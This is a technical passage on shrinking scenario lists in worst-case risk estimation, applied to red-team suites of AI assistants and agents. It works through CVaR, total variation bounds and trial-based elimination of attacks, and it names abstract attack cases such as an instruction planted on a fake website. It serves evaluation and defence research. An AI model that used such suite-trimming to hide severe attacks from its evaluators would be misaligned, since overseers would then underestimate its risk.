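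The first three counts match the rule for equal weights at each node. At radius 0.25, for example, two of eight realisations drop out at each step, which leaves 6 × 6 paths. Knowing which paths remain is more informative. At that radius, the realisation with low supply, low demand and a working plant is effective in the first step but not in the second. Rahimian and colleagues suggest that plant failures matter more later because shortages are worse then and replacement water is expensive.

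At radius 0.8, some high-supply realisations in the second step are also conditionally effective, but none of them is on an effective path because they occur only after ineffective first steps, like the administrator claim after small talk.

Bayraksan and colleagues report a larger example, a bond investment problem with five realisations per node and five uncertain steps, which gives 3,125 paths. Checking every path by re-solving the problem would require one further solution per path.

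| Radius at each node | Effective paths | Undetermined | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3,125 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 2,131 | 0 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 1,024 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.45 | 183 | 149 | 6% |
| 0.60 | 37 | 12 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0 | 0.3% |

The number of effective paths falls quickly because removals compound from step to step. At radius 0.25, 1,024 paths remain, which is the number left if one realisation in five drops out at every node (4⁵ = 1,024). But a radius of 0.25 at each of five steps allows up to 76% of the path probability to move. Few evaluators would choose a radius that large unless they knew almost nothing about how the test would unfold in real use.

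A tree can be harder to reduce than a list when the radius is small. If a node has n equally weighted branches, the evaluator can't remove any of them with a radius below 1/n. For example, ten equally likely messages at each of three steps give 1,000 possible conversations. The evaluator can remove 50 of these with a single ball of radius 0.05 over the complete conversations, but none with a ball of that radius at every node, because each message has a weight of 0.1.

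### What an agent test would need

Rahimian and colleagues' numerical example is about water planning, and they report no application to tests of AI agents. In principle, an evaluator who has measured a full tree once could skip whole branches when testing later versions, including every message or tool call in those branches. But this would require several things that agent tests often lack.

The tree has to be finite and known. A tree with five possible events at each of ten steps has 9,765,625 paths, so most suites would contain a small sample of them. If the sampled transcripts have no steps in common, their tree branches only at the root, and the nested estimate equals the single-stage one.

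Each node also needs nominal weights and a radius. The evaluator needs to know how often each follow-up comes after each history, and data are already scarce on how often attackers use each opening.

In the model of Rahimian and colleagues, decisions do not change the probabilities of later events, but an attacker's next message often depends on whether the assistant refused. One solution is to add nodes for the assistant's answers and weight them by their measured frequencies. Rahimian and colleagues allow the radius to differ between nodes, so the evaluator could set it to zero at the answer nodes. Every answer with positive frequency would then be conditionally effective, and only the attacker's choices could be removed. A new version of the assistant would answer differently, so the evaluator would have to measure the frequencies again.

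A developer also needs convex costs when using the reduced tree to choose between systems, though not when evaluating a fixed system. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues give an example with two options in which removing a scenario with zero worst-case probability lowers the optimal value from 2 to 1. A developer choosing between two system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) faces the same kind of choice. No setting lies between them, so the theorem can't guarantee that a path classed as ineffective is safe to drop.

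## Smaller sets with a bounded error

With 1,000 equally weighted scenarios and a total variation radius of 0.05, exact removal leaves 950. Removal can't shorten the list much further, even if the evaluator accepts a small change in the estimate, because the total probability of the dropped scenarios would exceed the radius. A much shorter list instead requires moving the probability of each dropped scenario to a similar one that stays.

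### The price of a removal

The table shows how much the estimate falls when each attack is removed on its own from the ten-attack suite, under total variation at radius 0.3.

| Attack removed | Loss | Estimate after removal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
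| Any one of 7 to 10 | 0.1 or less | 0.59 | 0 |

Removing attack 6 uses 0.1 of the radius, so the worst case can no longer move 0.1 of probability away from attack 8. The estimate loses 0.1 × 0.2 and regains 0.1 × 0.1, so it falls by 0.01. The same calculation for attack 1 gives a fall of 0.08. Removing attack 1 also lowers the estimate by another 0.06, for a total of 0.14, because the 0.3 of probability that the worst case moves now goes to a loss of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

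A set of kept scenarios preserves the estimate within ε if removing all the others lowers it by at most ε. At ε = 0 this is the definition of a preserving set. The evaluator has to calculate the effect of removing the other scenarios together, because their individual effects don't add up to the combined effect. Removing attack 1 alone lowers the estimate by 0.14 and removing attack 2 alone lowers it by 0.06, but removing both lowers it by 0.235, to 0.355.

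Under total variation, a tolerance doesn't let the evaluator remove more equally weighted scenarios, because exact removal already reaches the limit set by the radius. The tolerance only gives the evaluator more choice about which ones to remove. For example, if attack 6 needs an expert grader and attack 8 runs automatically, the evaluator can remove attacks 6, 9 and 10 and accept an estimate of 0.58. A tolerance doesn't allow more removals for the CVaR either, because the CVaR caps probabilities.

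Allowing a tolerance helps more with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where no scenario can be removed without changing the worst-case estimate. At radius 0.35, removing attack 10 changes the estimate by 0.012, and removing attacks 9 and 10 together changes it by about 0.035. A third attack cannot be removed, because setting a total probability of 0.3 to zero requires a divergence of at least log(1/0.7) = 0.357, which exceeds the radius.

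### Keeping the distribution close

Operations researchers were shortening scenario lists long before they studied effective scenarios. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003) look for a subset of a given size, with new weights, whose distribution is as close as possible to the original nominal distribution. They measure the change with a transport distance like the Wasserstein distance. Their method has no ambiguity set.

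Once the subset is fixed, the best weights follow from a simple rule. Each dropped scenario gives its weight to the nearest kept one, and the distance between the two distributions is

D = Σ qᵢ × (distance from i to the nearest kept scenario), summed over the dropped scenarios

Choosing the subset is harder, and *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (2022) classifies it as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The usual shortcut is forward selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the scenario that reduces D the most. When Dupačová and colleagues removed half the scenarios from an electricity-demand tree, the reduced tree kept about 90% relative accuracy.

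Because D multiplies each distance by a nominal weight, dropping a rare scenario is cheap even if it is severe. Suppose a suite has three tests of a coding assistant:

- a routine request, with weight 0.6 and loss 0.05
- a direct request for the password, with weight 0.39 and loss 0.1
- an instruction planted on a fake website, with weight 0.01 and loss 0.9

The two requests are a distance of 1 apart. The fake website is 2 from the direct request and 3 from the routine one. To keep two of the three tests, the evaluator compares the penalties for dropping each one, which are 0.6 for the routine request, 0.39 for the direct request and 0.02 for the fake website. The classical method drops the fake website and gives its weight to the direct request.

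The table compares this with dropping the routine request and giving its weight to the direct request, whose loss is similar.

| Estimate | All three tests | Fake website dropped | Routine request dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The classical choice is better for the mean, which the method is designed for, but it cuts the total variation estimate by more than half and the maximum to a ninth of its value.

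Using the losses to define the distance doesn't solve this by itself. If the distance between two tests is the difference between their losses, dropping the fake website gives a weighted distance of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is still less than the 0.0195 for the direct request or the 0.03 for the routine one. The figure is low because the test has a small nominal weight.

If the distance between two scenarios is the difference between their losses, the mean changes by at most D. The CVaR changes by at most D/α, where α is the share of the distribution in the tail, because the CVaR can multiply a scenario's weight by at most 1/α. In the example, the mean falls by 0.008 and the CVaR by 0.08, which are exactly these limits. D gives no useful limit on the change in the maximum, because a scenario with almost no weight can determine the maximum. It also gives no useful limit for the total variation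 estimate, which is partly a maximum.

More recent methods derive the distance between scenarios from the decision problem. In *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026) tested several such distances on the problem of choosing which power plants to switch on before demand is known. They made a plan from each reduced list and compared its average cost over the full list with that of the best plan. With about five scenarios, their own distance gave plans that came within 2.1% of the best cost on a small network and 0.4% on a large one. Commonly used distances often needed 25 scenarios or more. These errors measure the expected cost of a chosen plan, so they give no bound on a worst-case risk estimate for a fixed system, where there is no plan to choose.

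Coresets, a tool from computer science, need the same caution. A coreset is a small weighted subset of a data set whose total loss approximates that of the full set, usually within a factor of 1 ± ε, for every candidate solution. A fixed system has only one total to match, which is easy. In the ten-attack suite, attack 4 with weight 0.35 and attack 5 with weight 0.65 reproduce the mean of 0.335 exactly, but their maximum is 0.4 instead of 0.9, and their total variation estimate at radius 0.3 is 0.365 instead of 0.59.

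A coreset approximates the CVaR if it also approximates the average excess over a threshold t, for every t, because the CVaR is the smallest value, over all t, of t plus that average divided by α. Other coresets approximate a maximum, such as the radius of the smallest ball containing every data point, so the evaluator has to check which quantity a given guarantee covers.

### Merging scenarios with similar losses

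To avoid overlooking rare, severe scenarios, we need a bound that doesn't depend on the nominal weights. Suppose an evaluator groups the scenarios into clusters and chooses a representative for each, so that no scenario's loss differs from its representative's by more than ε. Replacing each scenario's loss with its representative's then changes the expected loss by at most ε under any distribution. The largest expected loss over any ambiguity set therefore also changes by at most ε. This bound applies to the mean, the CVaR, the total variation estimate and the maximum.

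The evaluator also needs an ambiguity set for the shorter list, which can be found by projecting the original set: for each distribution in it, add up the probabilities within each cluster. Under total variation, the projected set is a ball of the same radius around the combined nominal weights. Because merging does not reduce the radius, it can shorten the list more than removal can.

For the ten attacks, the evaluator could form four clusters:

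| Attacks in the cluster | Representative | Its loss | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 to 10 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The mean is now 0.34. At radius 0.3, the worst case moves 0.3 of the probability from attack 9 to attack 1, which adds 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The estimate is therefore 0.595, compared with 0.59 for the full suite, and it uses four attacks instead of the seven left by exact removal. The error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1, the largest difference in loss between an attack and its representative. The actual error is only 0.005 because some representatives overstate the losses in their clusters and others understate them.

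The number of clusters can stay fixed as the suite grows. Losses between 0 and 1 fit into 20 intervals of width 0.05, so 20 representatives are enough to preserve any worst-case risk estimate within 0.05, even for a suite of 1,000 scenarios. If the evaluator chooses the scenario with the highest loss in each interval, the estimate will never be lower than the full suite's.

Such a large reduction relies heavily on the measured losses. When the next version of the system is tested, the 20 representatives would stand in for 980 scenarios that nobody reruns. Two attacks that each succeed 30% of the time may exploit unrelated weaknesses, so a fix for one may not affect the other. The bound applies to a new version only if every loss in a cluster stays within 0.05 of the representative's.

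### A quality bound when there is a decision

Aigner, Denzler and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use clustering and projection for problems where someone also chooses a decision x. Each scenario is a list of positive numbers s, such as the costs of different items. The loss must rise when these numbers rise, and multiplying them all by a factor must multiply the loss by no more than that factor. (The bound changes for losses that grow faster, such as quadratic ones.) The method has four steps:

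1. Divide the scenarios into K clusters and choose a representative for each. Find the smallest α for which every scenario is at most α times its representative in every component, and the smallest β for which every representative is at most β times each scenario in its cluster. (This α is unrelated to the tail share of a CVaR.)
2. Project the ambiguity set by adding up the probabilities in each cluster. If the original set limits each scenario's probability to an interval, the limits for a cluster are the sums of its members' limits. An ellipsoid remains an ellipsoid.
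3. Solve the smaller problem to get a decision x̃.
4. Apply the bound: on the full list, the worst-case expected loss of x̃ is at most αβ times the lowest achievable one.

Write R(x) for the worst-case expected loss of x on the full list and R̃(x) for the same quantity on the reduced list. If x* is the best decision for the full list, then

R(x̃) ≤ αR̃(x̃) ≤ αR̃(x*) ≤ αβR(x*)

The first inequality replaces scenarios with their representatives, and the last replaces the representatives with the original scenarios. The middle one holds because x̃ is the best decision for the reduced list.

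No smaller factor works for every problem. Aigner and colleagues construct a case with two options. Under the single representative scenario, the first option costs 1 and the second slightly more, so the first is optimal in the reduced problem. But nearly all the probability is on a scenario in which the first option costs 10 and the second still costs about 1. The chosen option therefore costs almost ten times as much as the best one, and αβ is 10.

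For a fixed system, the useful results are the inequalities R ≤ αR̃ and R̃ ≤ βR, but they are weak for the ten attacks. Attacks 7 and 8 have twice the loss of their representative, so α is 2 and the upper limit on R is 1.19, although no loss can exceed 1. Attack 10 has a loss of zero, so no finite β exists for its cluster. Putting all the attacks that never succeed in their own cluster avoids this problem. But a ratio bound still gives the difference between 0.05 and 0.1 the same weight as the difference between 0.45 and 0.9. The additive bound suits a risk estimate better because its error is in the same units as the estimate.

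Aigner and colleagues tested the method on 17 small problems from MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems, and on 800 portfolio problems. They created the MIPLIB scenarios by varying the costs at random. In the portfolio problems, each scenario is one year's covariance matrix for a selection of NASDAQ-100 stocks, and the loss is the portfolio's variance. The last column of the table gives the worst-case loss of the chosen decision divided by the lowest achievable one.

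| Problems | Reduction | Saving in solution time | Loss relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 from MIPLIB | 5–50 scenarios to 1, 2 or 5 | Up to 100 times faster | Below 1.35 |
| The MIPLIB problem with the largest errors | 45 scenarios to 1 | Up to 99% at the strongest reduction, 50 to 1 | About 1.22 on average |
| Portfolio | 5–10 scenarios to 1, 2 or 3 | Grows exponentially with the reduction factor | Mostly 2.0 to 2.5 |

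These savings exclude the time spent on clustering. In the portfolio problems, finding the clusters with the best guarantee took a median of 8.4 seconds and up to 2,852 seconds. Standard k-means took a median of less than a millisecond. In the MIPLIB problem with the largest errors, k-means also gave slightly better decisions on average, despite its weaker guarantee.

With the clusters that had the best guarantee, the chosen portfolio had 2.0 to 2.5 times the worst-case variance of the best one, so it is hard to accept Aigner and colleagues' description of the portfolio errors as small. The MIPLIB results are more encouraging, and the errors shrank further as more data narrowed the ambiguity set. Neither set of problems resembles a red-team suite, where many losses may be exactly zero.

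### Fewer directions of change

*Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie, 2026) keeps every test and reduces the ways its input can change. The inputs are matrices, such as images or weather maps. An adversary adds a change Z to each input, and a budget ρ² limits the average squared size of these changes. For an 80 × 80 map, the adversary chooses 6,400 numbers per input.

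To shrink this problem, Zhu and colleagues allow only changes of the form

Z = UCVᵀ

The columns of U are a few patterns across the rows of the map, the columns of V are a few patterns across its columns, and C sets how strongly to combine them. U and V, together called the support, are the same for every input, so the adversary chooses only C. With four patterns of each kind, C has 16 numbers.

Let R be the worst-case risk with all changes allowed and R_S the worst-case risk within the support. The excluded risk is

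Δ = R − R_S

As with removing scenarios, the restriction can't raise the worst case, so Δ is never negative.

A support is lossless if Δ = 0. This condition resembles the rule for removing scenarios from a fixed-system evaluation, where some worst-case distribution must put no probability on any of the removed scenarios. Let λ be the multiplier on the budget constraint, as in the Wasserstein problem, and let Zᵢ* be the change to input i that maximises its loss minus λ times the squared size of the change. The support is lossless if and only if the kept patterns can reproduce every Zᵢ* exactly. This result requires λ > L/2, where L bounds the curvature of the loss. That holds whenever the radius is small enough and the loss has some slope at the original inputs.

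When the support is not lossless, Zhu and colleagues bound what it excludes:

(2λ − L)ρ(ρ − a) ≤ Δ ≤ (2λ + L)ρ(ρ − a)

Here a is the root-mean-square size of the part of the worst-case changes that lies within the support. If the changes lie entirely within the support, a equals ρ and both bounds are zero.

Their algorithm also computes lower and upper limits on R_S while it runs. The risk produced by any allowed set of changes is a lower limit. For the upper limit, the algorithm adds a correction of L/2 times the unused budget, which makes the problem concave (it has no separate local peaks), so the slope at the current point limits how much higher the corrected risk can go. The two limits meet only if the correction disappears, which for a curved loss means that the final changes use the whole budget. In one experiment with a loss that grows slowly for large errors, the limits met at the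 reference radius but not at 1.3 times that radius. These limits apply to R_S, so limiting the unrestricted risk R also requires a bound on Δ.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a model that forecasts average rainfall in 16 regions six hours ahead, using 730 maps of 80 × 80 cells. They tried two budgets, one that limits the total size of the changes and one that allows larger changes when neighbouring cells move together. They set each budget so that the unrestricted worst case doubled the nominal risk. With four row patterns and four column patterns, their support preserved the full worst-case risk to numerical precision under both budgets. Computation time fell from 0.669 seconds to about 0.001 under the first budget, and from 67 seconds to 0.129 under the second.

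Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, keeps the patterns that vary most across the maps. A support of the same size chosen this way left out 24.4% of the increase in worst-case risk under the first budget and 94.3% under the second. As with dropping the fake website, this method can discard something uncommon in the data that drives the worst case.

The reduction from 6,400 numbers to 16 is possible partly because the forecasting model, by design, uses only the 16 regional averages, so at most 16 directions can affect its loss. Zhu and colleagues note that a small lossless support need not exist, and a neural network that reads every cell might not have one. For an evaluator who perturbs images, the method could reduce the computation needed for each worst-case search, but not the number of images to test.

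## Finding the scenarios that matter without measuring everything first

The exact rules for removal require the loss in every scenario, so they can't save any trials on a first evaluation. How many trials they can save later depends on how the evaluator uses them.

One use of effective scenarios is to explain a finished evaluation. Zhou and Bayraksan suggest that decision-makers can use them to decide where to collect more data. In the ten-attack suite, under total variation at radius 0.3, attack 1 has a worst-case probability of 0.4, so an error of 0.1 in its measured loss moves the estimate by 0.04. The same error in attack 4 moves it by 0.01, and the estimate doesn't change if attack 10's loss is really 0.1 instead of 0.

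Another use is to shorten the next evaluation by treating the old losses as a forecast for the new version of the system. The shorter evaluation is only as reliable as that forecast. The hardest use is to stop the current evaluation early, because the evaluator has to decide which scenarios to drop after only a few trials of each.

### Guessing the tail

Researchers who optimise a decision against a CVaR face a similar problem. Arpón, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2018), in *Scenario Reduction for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, prove that all the scenarios whose cost at the best decision lies below the VaR are ineffective together. But finding those scenarios requires knowing the best decision, which is what the analyst is trying to compute.

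Their solution is to guess. The method is for two-stage problems, in which a planner makes a first decision, sees which scenario occurs, and then responds as cheaply as possible:

1. Choose a small, representative set of scenarios with a classical reduction method.
2. Solve the problem on that set to get an approximate decision.
3. Estimate the cost of that decision in every scenario, and discard the scenarios that fall below the VaR.
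4. Choose a fixed number of representatives from the rest, so that each remaining scenario is close to one of them.
5. Solve the CVaR problem on the representatives, with the CVaR level adjusted for the discarded weight.

Computing every cost in step 3 exactly would mean solving one linear programme per scenario. Arpón and colleagues avoid this with duality. In their problems, the dual programmes for different scenarios have the same constraints, so a dual solution from one solved scenario gives a lower limit on the cost in any other. Calculating that limit takes only a multiplication. The method estimates each scenario's cost using the highest limit available for that scenario.

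The method uses this guess without revising it. Arpón and colleagues show that a nearly optimal decision can still give the wrong set. Suppose two equally likely scenarios cost x and 2 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and the CVaR covers less than half the distribution. The first scenario's cost is below the VaR for every x below 1, but at the best decision, x = 1, both scenarios cost 1 and neither is below the VaR.

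They tested the method on three planning problems, each with 10,000 sampled scenarios and a CVaR over the worst 10%. They cut each list to 200, 300 or 400 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared the method with the classical reduction of Dupačová and colleagues, which does not account for the tail.

| Problem | Classical reduction | Reduction aimed at the tail |
|---|---|---|
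| LandS (energy investment) | With 300 scenarios, more than 15% off in at least half the runs | Very close to the true value |
| gbd (assigning aircraft to routes) | Less accurate | More accurate, but further off than on LandS |
| gbd-sk3 (gbd with different demand) | At most 0.5% off | More accurate still |

Exact removal can discard at most 9,000 scenarios, because the other 1,000 are in the tail. The further cut to a few hundred is an approximation. Arpón and colleagues measured accuracy but gave no running times, so their results don't show how much time the reduction saves.

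The gbd problem was harder because many scenarios had a cost exactly equal to the VaR and none had a lower cost. A red-team suite can easily have the same pattern. If a system never fails in 95% of equally weighted scenarios, the VaR at the 90% level is zero, and no loss is below zero. A rule that discards only scenarios below the VaR then removes nothing, although an evaluator of a fixed system can still remove some of the tied scenarios.

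Other methods revise the guess as they go. According to Arpón and colleagues, *Iterative scenario based reduction technique for stochastic optimization using conditional value-at-risk* (2014) solves the problem in rounds, each using only the scenarios that were in the tail at the previous round's decision. *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Stochastic Optimization with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also finds representative scenarios iteratively.

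He and Zhang (2025), in *An Efficient Scenario Reduction Method for Problems with Higher Moment Coherent Risk*, extend the idea to measures that penalise the largest losses more than the CVaR does. The second-order version, for a tail share α, is

min over t of t + (1/α) × √(Σ qᵢ × max(hᵢ − t, 0)²)

Without the square and the square root, this is the CVaR. Scenarios with losses below the best t contribute nothing to the sum, so they are ineffective. For the ten attacks with α = 0.5, the best t is about 0.454 and the estimate is 0.789. Only attacks 1, 2 and 3 have losses above t, while the CVaR over the worst half needs five attacks. He and Zhang tested their method on investment portfolios with 9 and 50 assets. They report that it gave more accurate solutions than existing methods with fewer scenarios, and still gave better results when every method kept the same number.

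Solvers can also use the guess to reduce their own computation. Benders decomposition, a standard method for large problems, alternates between a main problem that proposes a decision and smaller problems that evaluate that decision in each scenario. Zhou and Bayraksan describe a version for total variation that estimates which scenarios are effective as it runs, concentrates on those, and gradually discards the others.

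A solver can check at the end whether it discarded too many scenarios. Removing scenarios can't raise the optimal value, so the optimal value of the reduced problem is a lower limit on the true one. The worst-case cost of the chosen decision over the full list is an upper limit. If the two limits are equal, discarding the scenarios didn't change the optimal value. This check requires computing the cost in every scenario, but only once and for a single decision.

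### Why a test is not a cost function

The final check takes little computation for a planning problem because the cost function is a formula that a computer can evaluate at any decision, with the same result every time. Solving for the best decision over thousands of scenarios at once takes much more, and reducing the number of scenarios makes that problem smaller.

In a fixed-system evaluation, by contrast, nearly all the work is in running the tests, and sorting the resulting losses takes almost no time. Checking the reduced set against every scenario would require the full evaluation that the evaluator hoped to avoid. Each test also gives only a noisy measurement of the loss, and the evaluator usually has no equivalent of the dual solution with which to derive a guaranteed limit on one attack's loss from another's result.

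The structure of the suite sometimes provides such a limit. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (2015) shows that when the measure depends only on the tail, a large part of the possible outcomes may never enter the tail, whatever the decision. It identifies these outcomes in advance for problems where the loss can only rise as the uncertain quantities rise.

A red-team suite has this property if, for example, it allows the same attack 1, 5 or 20 attempts and counts a success in any of them, because extra attempts can't lower the chance of success. An evaluator who reports the maximum can therefore rule out the 1- and 5-attempt versions before running anything. For the CVaR, a scenario is safe to skip only if other scenarios known to be at least as harmful make up the whole tail share, which is a much stronger condition.

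The benefit also shrinks as the number of uncertain quantities grows, and *Problem-driven scenario generation* finds that the probability of a scenario falling in the part that can be ignored tends to zero. Comparisons become rare because one attack is seldom higher than another on every feature. If attacks differ in ten independent features, the chance that one of two random attacks is higher on all ten is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

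### Elimination by intervals

Without such structure, the evaluator has to learn from trials. After some trials of each scenario, a confidence interval gives a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ on each true loss hᵢ. The evaluator can permanently drop a scenario once Uᵢ is below a lower limit on the removal cut-off. Under total variation, that cut-off is VaR_ρ, or the next loss above it when the removed scenarios use up the radius exactly.

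The evaluator can find a lower limit on the cut-off by sorting the scenarios by their lower limits, from highest to lowest, and adding up their nominal weights until the total reaches 1 − ρ. Let ℓ be the lower limit of the last scenario added. If all the intervals are right, scenarios with a total weight of at least 1 − ρ have losses of ℓ or more. The scenarios with losses below ℓ then hold at most ρ of the weight, so the worst-case distribution can give them all zero weight. They include every scenario whose upper limit Uᵢ is below ℓ, so the evaluator can remove those scenarios together.

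The same argument applies to the CVaR if the evaluator stops adding when the total reaches the tail share instead of 1 − ρ. For the maximum, ℓ is the highest lower limit.

The table gives standard 95% intervals (the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, kind) for the ten attacks after 20 trials each.

| Attack | Failures in 20 trials | Measured loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
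| 2 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.17 |

Under total variation at radius 0.3, ℓ is the seventh-highest lower limit, which is only 0.01. Attack 10 never succeeded, but its true success rate could be as high as 0.17, so we can't certify even this attack as removable from these data. The earlier conclusion that attacks 8, 9 and 10 are removable depended on treating the measured losses as exact.

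The same 200 trials are more useful for measures that depend on the top of the list.

| Measure | ℓ | Removable if the losses were exact | Certified removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 0.01 | 3 attacks | None |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 0.36 | 7 attacks | 7 to 10 |
| Maximum | 0.68 | 9 attacks | 4 to 10 |

To be ruled out under the CVaR, attacks 7 to 10 only have to be less harmful than three others, and attacks 1, 2 and 3 are far more harmful. Under total variation, an attack has to be less harmful than seven others, and most of the attacks near that cut-off have low losses that are too similar to distinguish with 20 trials.

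Each interval behind these certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so with ten intervals, the probability that all are right is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. To raise that guarantee to 95%, the evaluator can use a 99.5% interval for each attack, which raises attack 10's upper limit from 0.17 to 0.26. With these wider intervals, only attack 10 remains certified for the CVaR, and only attacks 6 to 10 remain certified for the maximum.

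The evaluator can't show that dropping attacks 8, 9 and 10 leaves the total variation estimate unchanged, but may accept a small error. Dropping them lowers the estimate by their weighted losses minus the weighted losses of the three attacks that are truly the least harmful. The fall is therefore at most 0.1 × (0.32 + 0.25 + 0.17), or about 0.07. With the 99.5% intervals, the limit is 0.10.

### What certainty costs

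More trials would narrow the intervals, but running the same number for every scenario would waste most of them. A bandit algorithm instead uses the results so far to choose which scenario to test next. A simple version, successive elimination, starts by testing every scenario, then stops testing those clearly above or below the cut-off and uses the remaining trials on those near it.

The number of trials needed to tell two losses apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. Suppose the measured losses of the ten attacks don't change as trials accumulate. Separating attack 3 (loss 0.6) from attack 4 (0.4) then takes about 110 trials of each, while separating attack 9 (0.05) from attack 7 (0.1) takes about 480 of each.

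The table uses these figures to compare the number of trials needed to certify removals with the number those removals save, assuming later evaluations also run 20 trials per attack. It counts extra trials only for the attacks that need them.

| | Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | CVaR, worst 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks certified removable | 9 and 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Trials needed in all | 1,160 | 400 |
| Trials beyond the original 200 | 960 | 200 |
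| Trials saved on each later run | 40 | 140 |
| Later runs before the saving covers the cost | 24 | 2 |

Certifying removals under total variation makes little sense here. The trials saved would make up for the extra trials only after 24 further evaluations, and the system would have to keep the same weaknesses throughout. Even then, the evaluator couldn't certify the removal of attack 8, because no number of trials can show which of two attacks with equal losses is less harmful. For the CVaR, the savings make up for the extra trials by the second later evaluation.

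Both cases actually require more trials than these figures suggest, because the figures use a separate 95% interval for each attack. An evaluator who checks the intervals after every few trials also has more chances to stop on results that are misleading by chance. One way to correct for this is to divide the permitted error among the checks as well as the attacks. With ten attacks and ten checks, allowing a 5% chance of any error leaves 0.05% for each interval.

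### The upward bias of a worst case

Noise also distorts the estimate. If ten attacks each have a 50% chance of success, the true maximum loss is 0.5. With 20 trials of each, at least one attack will usually succeed in more than half its trials by chance, and the highest measured loss averages about 0.67.

The bias grows with the size of the suite. If a suite has 1,000 attacks that each succeed 10% of the time, and each is run 20 times, the highest measured loss averages about 0.37.

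Every worst-case risk estimate has this tendency. Write ĥᵢ for the measured loss, which is right on average, and R(ĥ) for the estimate computed from the measured losses. For any fixed distribution p in the ambiguity set, R(ĥ) is at least Σ pᵢĥᵢ, and the average of that sum over repeated experiments is Σ pᵢhᵢ. This is true for the worst-case distribution under the true losses too, so

average of R(ĥ) ≥ R(h)

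The bias disappears at radius 0, where the estimate is the mean. It is also small when one attack is well ahead of the others, as attack 1 is in the ten-attack suite.

A reduced suite has the same problem if the evaluator uses the same trials to select scenarios and report the estimate. Fresh trials solve this. The evaluator uses the first batch to choose a worst-case distribution p̂, reruns the scenarios with positive probability under p̂, and weights the new losses by p̂. On average, the new estimate equals the true risk under p̂. Because p̂ may not be the true worst-case distribution, that average can be below the true worst-case risk but never above it.

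On average, the first batch gives an estimate at or above the true worst case, and the second gives one at or below it. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that noise strongly influenced the selection. If the evaluator uses the fresh losses to search for the worst weights again, the upward bias returns.

Fresh trials can also make an unchanged system look safer. With the ten attacks that each succeed half the time, the evaluator reports a maximum of about 0.67, then tests the next version on only the attack that produced that maximum. The new result will average 0.5 even if the developer changed nothing. To judge whether the system improved, the evaluator has to compare the new result with fresh trials of the old version on the same reduced suite.

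### Predicting losses from other systems

Some scenarios might not need any trials if the evaluator can predict their losses from an earlier version of the system or a model that costs less to run. Zhou and Bayraksan suggest, as future work, using machine learning to identify effective scenarios.

If every predicted loss is within e of the true loss, the evaluator can treat each prediction as an interval from e below it to e above it and apply the elimination rule. This requires a bound on the largest error, which is much harder to establish than a small average error. A model that predicts 99% of losses almost perfectly may still mispredict the loss from the one attack that determines the maximum.

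Losses from an old version of a system can be used to choose a reduced suite for a new version, with bounded error. If the reduced suite preserved the old estimate exactly and no scenario's loss has changed by more than δ, the full and reduced estimates have each moved by at most δ. The reduced estimate is therefore at most 2δ below the full one.

The guarantee is of little use if a single attack's success rate changes a lot. If an update made attack 10 succeed every time, the total variation estimate for the full suite would rise from 0.59 to 0.71. A reduced suite without attacks 8, 9 and 10 would still give 0.59.

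Predictions from a different model need more caution. The shared failure points that Ailem and colleagues suspected give some reason to expect that one model's failures can help predict another's. But if the predictions understate the harm of the most harmful attacks, the test will leave those attacks out. This matters more for a worst-case estimate than for an average, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

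Suppose a team has 1,000 equally weighted attacks and wants the CVaR of the worst 5%, which is the average of the 50 highest losses. It runs all of them on a cheap model, then tests the 100 most successful on the expensive system. Leaving out the other 900 and averaging the 50 highest losses among the 100 tested gives a lower limit on the true CVaR. If five of the true top 50, each with a loss of 0.9, were not among the 100 tested, and attacks with losses of 0.5 took their places, the estimate would be too low by 5 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.04.

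The team can check for missed attacks by testing a random sample of the 900. Even if none of 100 sampled attacks reaches the cut-off, as many as 25 of the 900 could still do so, at 95% confidence, which is half the size of the tail. A sample this size would catch a screen that fails badly, but it can't show that the reduced set preserves the estimate.

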